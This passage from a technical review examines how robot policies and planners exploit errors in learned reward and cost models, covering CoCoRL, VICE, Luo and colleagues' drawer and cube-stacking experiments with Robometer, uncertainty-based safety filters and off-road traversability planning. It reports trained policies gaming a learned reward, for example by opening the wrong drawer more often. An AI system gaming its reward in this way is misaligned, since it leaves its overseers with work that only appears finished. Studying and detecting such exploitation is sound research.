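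On the original Ant, the imitation variant had performed as well as the method of Anwar and colleagues. The difference appeared only after transfer to the new robots, much as the flaws in the frozen rewards appeared when new agents were used. The true constraint was a single straight boundary, which both new robots could apparently respect without much difficulty. When a change of body is more demanding, the inferred constraint may also contain the demonstrator's dynamics, as Qadri and colleagues showed.

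Anwar and colleagues' method favours the fewest restrictions that explain the demonstrations, so a state with no evidence against it tends to count as safe. Lindner and colleagues' method, CoCoRL, instead accepts only combinations of demonstrated behaviour.

CoCoRL describes each policy by its expected discounted totals of certain features, such as time spent too close to other cars. The true cost must be a weighted sum of these features. If two policies are each within a cost limit, choosing between them at random gives an average cost that is also within it. The feature totals of all such mixtures of the demonstrated policies form a convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains the demonstrations' totals, and CoCoRL requires a new policy's totals to lie inside it.

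Suppose the delivery robot has three demonstrated policies. The first spends 4 per cent of its time close to people and none on the road, the second spends 2 per cent on the road and none close to people, and the third does neither. CoCoRL accepts a policy that spends 2 per cent close to people and 1 per cent on the road, because this is an even mixture of the first two. It rejects one that spends 3 per cent close to people and 1 per cent on the road, even if the true limits are 5 and 3 per cent, because the demonstrations don't show that this policy is safe. Lindner and colleagues prove that no set of policies larger than the one CoCoRL accepts can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions.

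The CoCoRL experiments used small grids and a simulated road junction, where the true limits allowed speeding and driving too close to other cars on up to 20 per cent of steps each, leaving the road on up to 10 per cent and collisions on up to 5 per cent. In one test, the demonstrations contained only left and right turns, and the new task was to go straight on. In another, the other drivers were cautious in the demonstrations and aggressive afterwards. CoCoRL's policies stayed within the limits in every setting. Policies trained with penalties learned from the same demonstrations usually avoided crashes, since crashes also lowered the reward, but they broke the limits on speed and distance. Violations were much more frequent when the penalties were combined with a new reward.

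Copying the demonstrated policies was safe on the grids until the researchers changed how actions moved the agent. The copied actions then led to different places. CoCoRL's constraint still applied because it limits where the agent spends its time rather than which actions it takes.

The search sometimes found no acceptable policy, and the car then stood still before the junction, which is safe but earns no reward. The method needed about 200 demonstrations to achieve high returns. Whenever the search found a policy inside the hull, Lindner and colleagues confirmed that the policy met the true limits.

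The guarantee also depends on accurate features. At the junction, the simulator provided features for whether the car was too close, too fast, off the road or in a collision, so CoCoRL had to learn only how much of each was acceptable. A robot with a camera would need a classifier to detect when it was too close to someone. If that classifier missed people behind glass, a policy that repeatedly passed too close to them would have the same feature totals as one that never went near them, and CoCoRL would accept both.

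## Robot arms trained or guarded by learned visual judges

A robot arm that works from camera images has no simulator to provide the state of the scene, so its engineers train a model to evaluate the images. Most experiments with these models study success detectors, which estimate from images whether a robot has completed its task. The robot receives this estimate as its reward.

A false success is a high score for a task that the robot hasn't completed. It corresponds to a cost classifier's false negative, because adding an undeserved reward and omitting a penalty for danger both make a policy score better than it should.

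A policy trained on a success score always gains from a higher score, so training keeps pushing it towards whatever the detector overrates. A policy trained under a cost limit, however, only has to keep its predicted cost below the limit. Lowering the cost further brings no benefit, and a false negative helps only if it gives access to more reward, like the gap behind the bus shelter. Experiments with success detectors can show which errors a policy can find in an image classifier, but they probably overstate how strongly training under a cost limit would favour those errors.

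### Early success classifiers

Showing a robot pictures of a finished task is usually easier than writing a formula for it. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) points out two problems with training a classifier on such pictures. It is unclear which states should serve as examples of failure, and a reward based on the classifier may not lead to the intended behaviour. The Robohub article *End to end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, written by the method's developers, gives an example in which a robot arm had to push a green object onto a red marker. The arm moved in a peculiar way, and the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 even though the object was not on the marker. The training examples had not included this kind of failure.

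The remedy in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, or VICE, is to treat the states that the policy visits as examples of failure and to keep retraining the classifier on them. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, give the classifier as

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

Here $D$ is the estimated probability that a state and action came from the person's examples of success rather than from the policy, and $f$ is the reward. If the policy settles on behavior that the classifier wrongly scores as success, examples of that behavior soon fill the set of failures, and retraining lowers $f$ for them. The examples of success don't change during training, so the method needs many of them, on the order of 50,000 when it works from images.

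The equivalent for a cost classifier would be to label everything the policy does as unsafe unless it resembles a known safe example. Inverse constraint learning makes a similar comparison, and both approaches risk forbidding safe behavior.

Singh and colleagues needed only 80 examples of success per task because a person also labeled some states during training. At fixed intervals, the robot showed the person the state with the highest success score since the last query, and the person said whether the task was complete. The researchers had first tried a standard rule that picks the states on which the classifier is least certain, but it didn't work very well. The classifier may give a score close to 1 to a state where the task isn't complete, and a rule that picks scores near 0.5 would miss that state.

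The researchers tested this on a real arm that had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book into a gap on a shelf. Training took between 90 minutes and 4 hours. The person labelled fewer than one in 200 of the states the robot visited. The table gives success rates over ten trials. Its VICE columns refer to a faster version that they adapted for real robots.

| Task | Questions | Fixed classifier | Classifier with questions | VICE | VICE with questions |
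|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Cloth | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The zeros for the fixed classifier don't prove that the policies exploited it. In simulated versions of two other tasks, opening a door and picking up a ball, most agents also failed when they received the true success signal, which gives no feedback until the task is complete. Too little guidance may also explain some of the failures on the real arm.

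Both "yes" and "no" answers became training examples for the ordinary classifier, but only "yes" answers did for VICE, because it already counts visited states as failures. The improvement from adding questions to VICE therefore came from new examples of success, not from a person exposing false successes.

For a cost classifier, the rule for choosing which frames to ask about would have to consider reward as well as predicted cost, as in the adaptation of ReQueST suggested earlier. High success scores are rare until the robot is good at its task, so each one is worth checking, but low predicted costs are common, and the frame with the lowest would probably show an empty pavement.

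### A detector that accepts the wrong drawer

Robot engineers can now use general-purpose reward models, which score a video of a robot against a written instruction, instead of training a detector for each task. Luo and colleagues trained policies against two of these, Robometer and RoboReward-8B, without updating either. The simulator recorded what the robot did, but the reward models could not access that record.

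In the main task, a simulated arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-drawer failure if the arm fails the task and pulls the upper drawer out more than 20 millimetres further. Robometer received eight frames from each attempt, and the reward was its estimated probability of success at the last frame. Each training run used 5,040 attempts.

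Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. The table shows the changes in percentage points, averaged over five training runs each for Robometer and the true signal, and three each for the others.

| Reward during training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
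| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True signal from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-drawer failures rose in all five Robometer runs, by 9.2 to 13.5 points. The policies trained on the true signal had the same starting point, cabinet and training algorithm, so the difference came from the reward.

The published recipe rewards progress at each step and ends an attempt once Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6. This turns the score into a yes-or-no decision, as a threshold does for a cost classifier. In a separate set of drawer attempts, this rule classified 73 per cent of real successes and 89 per cent of wrong-drawer failures as successes.

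The researchers then ran the policies on a real Franka arm without further training, in front of a cabinet that matched the simulated one. Each kind of policy had 120 trials, in mixed order. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of trials, the policies trained against Robometer in 24.2 per cent, and those trained on the true signal in 10.0 per cent. The difference between the last two is 14.2 points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 25, so its direction is much more certain than its size. Success also rose, from 10.8 to 17.5 per cent with Robometer and to 20.0 per cent with the true signal, so a team that tracked only success would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer openings with Robometer.

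How far this applies to a cost classifier depends on the reward paired with it. Suppose the upper drawer holds medicines that a household robot must leave alone, and a cost classifier confuses the drawers in the same way. If the robot earns reward only for opening the middle drawer, it gains nothing from the classifier's mistake. It would exploit the mistake if, for example, opening the upper drawer first made the middle one easier to open.

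### Why the accuracy check passed

The AUROC, a common measure of a detector's accuracy, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Robometer's AUROC on the initial policy's attempts was 0.850, but it was 0.539 when Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-drawer failures.

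The overall figure is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{all failures}}=\lambda_W\,A_{\text{wrong drawer}}+(1-\lambda_W)\,A_{\text{other failures}},$$

where $\lambda_W$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer. There were 72 of these among 424 failures, so $\lambda_W$ is 0.17. In most of the other failures the arm achieved little, and Robometer separated them from successes with an AUROC of 0.914. The average is then $0.17\times0.539+0.83\times0.914$, or 0.85. Even if every wrong-drawer failure had outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

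A cost classifier can have high recall and still miss every example of one kind of unsafe state. Suppose 95 of 100 unsafe test frames show a pedestrian in the open and five show one behind glass. A classifier that catches the 95 and misses all five has a recall of 95 per cent.

To find out what Robometer had failed to learn, the researchers scored the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", all scores fell to almost zero, so the scores do depend on the type of task. With "open the top drawer", however, attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that had opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. The scores depended on whether a drawer was opening, but barely on which drawer the instruction specified. Subtracting the score for the wrong instruction from the score for the right one didn't help, because most wrong-drawer failures still ranked above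 successes.

### Predicting exploitation before training

Under the exponential tilt described earlier, weak optimisation makes a behaviour more common if its average score is higher than that of the behaviours it can replace. On the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Wrong-drawer failures therefore didn't have to outscore successes to become more common. They mainly replaced failures in which the arm had achieved little, which made up 69 per cent of attempts.

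Luo and colleagues tracked this replacement attempt by attempt in a second drawer study, which started from a policy already trained against learned rewards. Across five training runs with Robometer, among test attempts that had initially failed in ways other than a wrong-drawer failure, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Stopping training early would not have avoided the problem, since wrong-drawer failures had increased at each of the four checkpoints.

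Stronger optimisation had a different effect in a simplified version of the drawer task, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, each of which made the arm behave in a certain way. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4, so anyone tracking the success rate would have noticed the problem.

The researchers then tested the rule on a different task, in which the arm has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stands nearby. The initial policy usually picked a cube by its position, so a stack made with the decoy took the place of a correct one. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of two positions, whichever cube was there. The researchers made a prediction for each arrangement before training on it.

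| Arrangement | Prediction for wrong stacks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-red decoy in the second position | more | 20% | 69% |
| Same cubes, swapped | no increase | 18% | 0% |
| Decoy in the second position, sometimes near-red and sometimes blue | no increase | 18% | 0% |

In the last arrangement, Robometer gave very low scores to stacks of the blue decoy. The policy had a single position preference for both decoys, and the average score across them favoured the red cube's position. In the two arrangements without an increase, the policies trained against Robometer stacked the right cube in 84 and 88 per cent of attempts. The same reward model could therefore produce a good policy or a very bad one, depending on where the cubes stood.

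The resulting check takes four steps:

1. Run the initial policy a few hundred times.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Expect more wrong-object failures if their average score is higher than that of the attempts they can replace.

Luo and colleagues applied this check to nine studies, making seven of the nine predictions before training. In five studies, they predicted that training on the learned reward would lead to more wrong-object failures than training on the true signal. The increase occurred in those five and not in the other four. The nine studies cover only two tasks and share initial policies, so they are weaker evidence than nine independent tests would be. The check doesn't depend on a simulator. On videos of the real arm running the initial policy, wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.59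 and all trials averaged 0.10, so the check would have predicted the increase there too.

Across the simplified drawer runs with Robometer, changes in the frequency of wrong-drawer failures correlated much more strongly with a gap in average scores than with accuracy. The gap between the average score of wrong-drawer failures and that of all attempts had a correlation of 0.80 with the change in frequency. Accuracy, measured as the AUROC between successes and wrong-drawer failures, had a correlation of 0.10.

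Step 4 requires judgement about which outcomes can replace which. In the swapped arrangement, wrong stacks averaged about 0.52, compared with 0.34 for all attempts and 0.73 for correct stacks. Comparing wrong stacks with all attempts would have predicted that wrong stacks would become more common, but they disappeared. The person labelling the attempts also has to know which failure to look for, and the initial policy has to commit it at least sometimes. If the Road Runner agent had never visited the top right-hand corner early in training, the check could not have flagged that behaviour.

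For a cost classifier, the score in step 3 would be reward minus $\lambda$ times predicted cost. At the bus stop with $\lambda=2$, squeezing behind the shelter scores 1 and the average visit scores 0.10, so the check predicts that squeezing behind the shelter will become more common. Because $\lambda$ changes during training, engineers would have to repeat the comparison for a range of values. Luo and colleagues tested the check only on rewards.

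### Hiding the wrong drawer from the reward model

When the check predicts a problem, the reward has to change, and Luo and colleagues changed it without using labels. After each simulated attempt, they moved every object that the instruction didn't name back to its starting position, rendered the eight frames again and gave them to Robometer. In the new frames, an attempt that had opened only the upper drawer appeared to have opened nothing. The average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, so the check predicted no increase in these failures.

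Training on the re-rendered frames raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, about the same as training on the true signal. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent. On the real arm, the new policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials, compared with 24.2 per cent for the original Robometer policies. The failures returned when the frames were re-rendered without moving anything back, so the improvement came from moving things back.

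A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre. It would have withheld reward from 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, because the arm had also nudged another drawer that far. Training with this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts.

Re-rendering would be a poor way to fix a cost classifier. If the arm knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer, the reset stands the glass up again before the model receives the frames. The reset is harmless when the model only judges whether the middle drawer is open, but a cost classifier could not detect the accident.

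### Filters that call unfamiliar situations safe

The initial drawer policy already made the mistake that training later amplified. Models that judge danger must also handle situations nobody has recorded. Seo and colleagues studied such situations with a safety filter, which lets a robot follow its normal policy until the predicted outcome looks unsafe and then substitutes a safer action. The filter has the same kind of world model, failure classifier and critic as the system in the hotplate experiment, and the classifier's output $\ell(z)$ is again negative for failures.

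To guard against errors like the simulated car's predicted jump to safety, the researchers take the ensemble's disagreement, described earlier, as a measure $u$ of epistemic uncertainty. They then replace the classifier's output with

$$\tilde\ell=\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a threshold and $\kappa$ a positive constant. If $u$ exceeds $\epsilon$, the result is negative and the filter treats the prediction as a failure, whatever the classifier outputs. The critic then learns to avoid actions that lead towards such predictions.

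The uncertainty estimate has to cover the action as well as the state, because the world model tends to predict familiar-looking states even for unfamiliar actions. In one test, the training data for the simulated car contained no failures. The filter classified 44 per cent of unsafe states as safe when the detector checked only whether the predicted state was unusual, and 5 per cent when the detector used the ensemble's disagreement about each state and action.

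Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction. For Jenga, they used 30 recorded runs that the model had not trained on:

1. For each run, find the level of uncertainty that 90 per cent of its steps stay below.
2. Sort the 30 levels and take the 28th smallest as the threshold.

For a new run from the same source, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that no more than a tenth of its steps exceed the threshold. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but not how many dangerous situations the filter misses, because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar failures to calibrate on. Feldman and colleagues' method, described earlier, calibrates on recorded errors, so it does limit misses, but only for errors like those recorded.

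In the test without recorded failures, raising the threshold by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states classified as safe from 5 to about 56 per cent. Lowering it by 0.3 reduced the share of safe states classified as safe from 93 to 85 per cent.

The researchers also measured how the benefit depends on the amount of failure data. They trained filters on 1,000 careful runs of the car plus a varying number of random ones, some of which entered the forbidden area. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a filter's accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe states.

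| Random runs added | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure classifier alone | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| With uncertainty threshold | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The threshold made no difference with 500 or more random runs. The threshold is most useful to a team that has little data on failures, as is usual when failures are dangerous or expensive.

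On a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, the improvement came at a price:

| Filter | Failed | Ran out of time | Share of actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Failure classifier alone | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With uncertainty threshold | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The researchers repeated this with a policy that imitated safe demonstrations. The filter without a threshold increased failures from 44 to 51 per cent. With the threshold, failures fell to 15 per cent, but the arm ran out of time in 28 per cent of attempts.

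In the hardware test, a Franka arm replayed 50 recorded movement sequences that had each brought down the Jenga tower. The tower still fell in 82 per cent of replays with the failure classifier alone and in 8 per cent with the uncertainty threshold. Because the test used only sequences that had ended in failure, it can't show how often the filter would interrupt safe play. A person played with the filter running and could make careful moves freely, but the paper gives no figures for this. The test also provides little evidence about exploitation, because the sequences were fixed in advance and no policy could learn which risky movements the filter allowed.

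In a simulation closer to the CMDP setting, Seo and colleagues trained a policy for the block task on recorded data, subtracting half the uncertainty from its reward instead of using a filter. The policy failed in 63 per cent of attempts, and in 95 per cent when the blocks varied in size, weight and friction. Adding the filter to the same policy reduced these failure rates to 26 and 36 per cent. Enough reward can outweigh a penalty on uncertainty, just as it can outweigh one on predicted cost. But Seo and colleagues report only one penalty weight, and the policy's reward came from a learned model, so its errors may have caused some of the failures.

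### Does unfamiliar mean unsafe?

The method assumes that an unfamiliar situation is dangerous enough to avoid. This is sensible for Jenga, where an untried push can bring down the tower. But most unfamiliar things on a pavement are harmless, and a delivery robot that avoided every new shopfront or umbrella would complete few deliveries. The assumption also failed in the researchers' car experiment. When the car steered around an obstacle, it could leave the camera frame, which was safe but unlike anything in the training data. To stop the filter from penalising this, Seo and colleagues tracked the car's true position and switched off the uncertainty penalty outside the frame, which a robot that relies on its camera couldn't do.

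A visible change to the scene does not always make the model uncertain. When the researchers changed the colour of the target block in Jenga, the uncertainty stayed below the threshold and the filter kept working. When the scene changed much more, even the filter's backup action had an uncertain outcome, so the system stopped the arm. Stopping is safe for this arm, but it may not be for other robots, such as one crossing a road.

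The opposite mistake, treating the familiar as safe, is more serious for a cost classifier. The ensemble measures uncertainty about what will happen next, but the failure classifier can be wrong about a state that every network predicts correctly. For example, late takeovers may teach a delivery robot's classifier that brushing past people is safe. If the robot has thousands of such frames in its data, the networks will agree about what comes next, and their uncertainty will stay below the threshold. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can still be wrong for a familiar transition. An uncertainty threshold mainly addresses missing coverage, one of the three origins of a blind spot described earlier.

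Failure labels and an uncertainty threshold also work better together. On the block task, a filter trained only on successful runs, which had to treat every failure as unfamiliar, still let the arm fail in 28 per cent of attempts. The filter with both labels and a threshold reduced this to 20 per cent.

### Hard negatives

Engineers often use hard negatives, which are failures that closely resemble successes, to address a classifier's confident mistakes about familiar scenes. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) used them to train a real arm on four assembly tasks, including pushing a memory module into its slot on a computer's mainboard. Each task had its own success classifier, trained on about 1,500 images of success and 3,000 of failure and then frozen. The failures deliberately included parts that were crooked or only halfway in, and memory modules touching the wrong slot, a mistake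 much like opening the wrong drawer. For a cost classifier, the equivalent would be unsafe scenes that look safe, such as a pedestrian behind glass.

Johannsmeier and Narang write that these examples reduce false successes, but they don't compare their classifiers with any trained without the examples. Their final policies succeeded in 98 to 100 per cent of trials, which doesn't show that the examples helped either. Training began with 20 demonstrations per task, and an operator took over whenever the arm behaved unsafely or badly. The operator would probably have interrupted an exploit before the policy could learn it.

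Luo and colleagues also recommend training reward models on hard negatives, such as videos showing the right action on the wrong object. They didn't retrain Robometer on such videos, but one of their control experiments provides indirect evidence. They fitted a small success classifier to 384 labelled drawer attempts, many of them by policies that had already trained against a learned reward. Starting from the second initial policy, training against this classifier raised success by 15.8 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged (down 1.2 points). Training against Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8. Multiplying the two scores worked no better than using the small classifier alone. A classifier fitted to a few hundred labels from the right task therefore worked better than a general-purpose model. How much the hard failures contributed is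 unknown, because the two models also differed in design, input and labels, and the experiment included no version trained only on ordinary failures.

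## Learned terrain and collision costs in navigation

Robots that travel over open ground also rely on learned models to interpret camera images and laser scans. Most of the studies below use a planner that repeatedly searches a map of predicted costs for the route with the lowest total, rather than training a policy against the learned cost. This search is also optimisation, so it can exploit the same kinds of error.

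### From laser scans to a route

Traversability is how safely and easily a particular robot can cross a piece of ground. Frey, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Locomotion Policy Guided Traversability Learning using Volumetric Representations of Complex Environments*, predict it for ANYmal, a four-legged robot:

1. Software merges the robot's laser scans into a three-dimensional grid of 10-centimetre cells, each marked free or occupied.
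2. A neural network gives each cell where the robot could stand a traversability $T$ between 0 and 1, an estimate of how often a short movement from there would succeed.
3. The planner links each traversable cell to its neighbours. A move from position $p$ to position $p'$ costs $\|p'-p\|+\lambda\,(1-T(p'))$, which is the distance plus a penalty for risk.
4. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the cheapest path through a network, returns the route.

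The weight $\lambda$ is a fixed penalty, not a Lagrange multiplier, and Frey and colleagues set it to 0.1. If distances are in metres, crossing 2 metres of ground with a traversability of 0.5 adds 1 to the cost, so the planner will detour by up to a metre to avoid it. If the network wrongly predicts 0.95 for that ground, the planner will detour by at most 10 centimetres.

Other robots use model predictive path integral control (MPPI). This planner samples a thousand or more random control sequences, predicts where each would take the robot, and combines them, giving the most weight to those with the lowest cost.

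### Why the chosen route costs more than predicted

Suppose a planner compares ten routes that all have a true cost of 10. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of ten such errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations below zero, so the chosen route has an average predicted cost of

$$10-1.54\times2\approx6.9.$$

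When a planner picks the route with the lowest estimated cost out of ten, that estimate is on average about 3 below the route's true cost, even though none of the ten estimates is biased. With 200 routes, the average gap grows to about 5.5. Real routes often share stretches of ground, and therefore errors, so their gap would grow more slowly. Selecting for low estimates also makes cost critics underestimate.

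In this example the robot's choice makes no difference, because every route has the same true cost. If we add a familiar path with a true cost of 8, which the network estimates exactly, the planner still picks one of the other ten routes 82 per cent of the time and incurs a cost of 10 instead of 8. Choosing the lowest estimate therefore draws the robot towards terrain where the network makes large errors, which is often unfamiliar terrain.

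Researchers could test whether a planner is exploiting errors by comparing its chosen routes with random routes between the same points. If the network misses more hazards per metre on the chosen routes, the search is selecting for the network's errors. The field trials below count failures without making this comparison, so they show that learned costs were wrong but not how much the search contributed to the failures.

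### Ground that nobody drives on

The network makes large errors on dangerous ground partly because it was trained on few examples of such ground. Many systems learn from the robot's own travels, marking the ground it crossed as traversable. But *Scene-Agnostic Traversability Labeling and Estimation via a Multimodal Self-supervised Framework* (2025) points out that a robot can't safely collect examples of dangerous ground by driving over it. *Do You Know the Way?* (2025) gives the same reason for having a person help with the labelling.

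As with safe demonstrations, treating everything else as unsafe would rule out much harmless ground. *SyNeT* (2026) instead adds artificial examples of impassable ground to the training data to reduce "false positives", which in that paper means impassable ground that the model classifies as traversable. For a cost classifier, these would be false negatives.

Simulated robots can fail without damage. Frey and colleagues made simulated ANYmal robots attempt each short movement ten times and used the share of successes as the label. They collected the equivalent of 57 years of walking, including the failures. However, they tested the planner by drawing routes on recorded scans of a forest and a cave, so they couldn't measure how often the robot would have fallen.

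A label also depends on the robot that produced it. In an example from *FLINT* (2026), a robot heavy enough to crush a bush produces data that marks the bush as traversable, but a smaller robot can't get through. The label is a false negative for the smaller robot.

### Trees, logs and walls

Jia, Li and How (2025), in *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability*, tested three navigation systems on a Scout Mini, a small wheeled robot. One was WayFASTER, an existing method that learns to predict traction, the ratio of a robot's actual speed to its commanded speed. They trained it on fewer than 2,000 samples from a different robot, a Husky, which had driven over roads, tall grass and roots without deliberately hitting any trees. An MPPI planner then chose the route.

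The robot had to reach goals about 9 metres away in five places, with three trials in each. With WayFASTER, it succeeded in 1 of 15 trials. It failed every trial in the four places with tree trunks, and in the fifth it hit a thin tree in two of three trials. A second system, which rated the ground by its shape, succeeded in 4 trials. Jia and colleagues' TRAIL, which combines the kinds of information the other two use, succeeded in 13.

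Jia and colleagues also ran the systems in a simulated forest, where WayFASTER reached the goal in 9 of 24 trials. It treated a tree and a fallen log as traversable, which they attribute to the lack of similar obstacles in the training data. Some rocks were so covered in leaves that they looked like the ground. More labelled images might not have helped with these rocks, just as they would have helped little with the colour images of hot wax.

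WayFASTER would probably perform better with more data, and the change of robot may have contributed to the failures on the Scout Mini. A planner did the optimising in both settings, and the study shows errors but does not show that the planner exploited them.

In *Hybrid Imitative Planning with Geometric and Predictive Costs in Off-road Environments*, Dashora, Shin and colleagues (2021) had a simulated Husky robot drive around at random, then removed every sequence that ended in a crash. Their model learned from more than 200,000 remaining examples which paths were typical of safe driving, and gave unusual paths a high cost. The planner picked the lowest-cost path from 200 candidates. In an environment with new obstacles, the robot could drive into a wall that the learned cost had missed. The researchers tested each method on 300 pairs of starting points and goals per environment, but they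 report success rates for complete trips, which don't separate missed obstacles from other failures.

Errors also arise where the sensors can't see the ground. In *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026), a levee hid the flat ground beyond it from a robot's sensors. The planner that relied on those sensors sent the robot up the embankment and dangerously close to water. A second planner used a cost map learned from overhead data and took the robot around the levee at a safe distance.

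### A policy trained on a learned terrain cost

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Traversability-Aware Legged Navigation by Learning from Real-World Visual Data*, trained a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, outdoors to reach goals while avoiding piles of leaves, cobblestones and a sand-filled bunker. The policy's reward subtracted half of a learned terrain cost at each step.

The terrain cost came from the controller that moves the robot's legs. While training this controller in simulation, the researchers also trained a critic to predict its future reward. The predicted reward is lower on difficult ground, and the terrain cost is the difference between that prediction and the one for flat ground under the same speed and turning commands. The commands are kept the same because they also affect the prediction. Otherwise, the navigation policy, which chooses the commands, could lower its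 cost by choosing commands with a high predicted reward.

In simulation, Zhang and colleagues measured how long the robot spent on slippery ground. In a scene with few obstacles, policies trained with the critic-based cost averaged 2.23 seconds there, compared with 3.14 seconds for policies trained with a simpler cost, the difference between commanded and actual speed. The researchers explain that speed alone misses problems such as slipping feet and an unsteady body. The policies trained with the simpler cost may have exploited those omissions, or they may have learned less because the cost gave them less information, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

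On the real robot, the policy trained among leaves also avoided small piles of leaves in a new place. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the policy struggles with new terrain textures, such as sand, but do not report how many times it failed on them.

### Planning for the worst outcomes

One way to make a planner more cautious is to have it judge routes by their worst outcomes instead of their average outcome. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. Suppose a network predicts that driving over a patch of gravel certainly costs 2, while driving over a strange object in the road costs 1 with 90 per cent probability and 8 with 10 per cent probability. The object's average cost is 1.7, so a planner that uses averages drives over it. Over the worst fifth of outcomes, the object's average cost is $(8+1)/2=4.5$ and the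 gravel's is still 2, so a planner that uses CVaR chooses the gravel.

*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on a full-size all-terrain vehicle, using labels from about four hours of expert driving. As in inverse constraint learning, training compares the expert's path with that of a learner, here an MPPI planner, and raises the cost where only the learner went. This corrects underestimated costs on shortcuts, but only in scenes like those in the recordings. The network also learns to fill in parts of the map that the sensors haven't covered yet.

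The vehicle then drove a snowy course of about 1.4 kilometres. A safety operator intervened if a collision appeared imminent or the vehicle stopped making progress.

| System | Collisions | Interventions, including collisions | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned cost without map filling | 1 | 4 | 4.33 |
| Map filling with a hand-designed cost formula | 1 | 1 | 5.23 |
| Map filling with learned cost | 2 | 2 | 4.79 |
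| Map filling with learned cost and CVaR | 0 | 1 | 4.49 |

The course included traffic cones, which were unlike anything in the training data. The learned cost was too low without CVaR, so the planner chose a path straight through them. Adding CVaR made the vehicle go around them over the grass. It reduced collisions from two to none and interventions from two to one, but made the vehicle about 6 per cent slower.

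The paper's abstract reports a larger improvement, 80 per cent fewer navigation errors. This matches the drop from five errors in the first row to one in the last if collisions and interventions are added together. But that counts collisions twice, because every collision is already among the interventions, which fell from four to one, or by 75 per cent. With counts this small, a single extra collision would change the result substantially. The hand-designed formula also needed only one intervention and was faster, though its intervention was for a collision.

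The version without map filling gave a low cost to vegetation outside the camera's view, directly between the vehicle and its next waypoint. The planner steered the vehicle into the vegetation, where it got stuck. The underestimated cost did the most damage where it offered a shortcut, as we would expect when a planner selects routes with low estimated costs, but one incident can't establish a pattern.

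CVaR helps only if the network predicts some chance of a bad outcome. If it gives the cones a cost of 1 with certainty, their CVaR is also 1. *Learning Risk-aware Costmaps for Traversability in Challenging Environments* (Fan, Dey and colleagues, 2021) shows that predictions of the worst outcomes can be less accurate in new places. Fan, Dey and colleagues trained a network on laser scans from Spot, another four-legged robot, using costs calculated by a hand-built formula as labels. The network predicted the risks in a limestone cave less accurately when they left the cave out of the training data. They evaluated the maps on recorded data and did not use them to drive a robot.

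### Penalties on unfamiliar ground

A planner can also add a penalty wherever the network lacks training data. An early example is *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017). Their network predicted the probability of a collision and the uncertainty of that prediction, and the robot moved more slowly when the uncertainty was high. This work inspired Zhang and colleagues' measure of uncertainty. They run the critic several times with some connections switched off at random, and rely more on the speed-based cost when the outputs differ.

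Such a penalty can make a planner less likely to choose routes whose costs are underestimated, but only if some routes are more uncertain than others. Adding 4 to the cost of all ten routes in the earlier example would not change which one has the lowest cost. Adding 4, or two standard deviations, to the ten uncertain routes but not to the familiar path reduces the chance of a wrong choice from 82 per cent to about 1 per cent.

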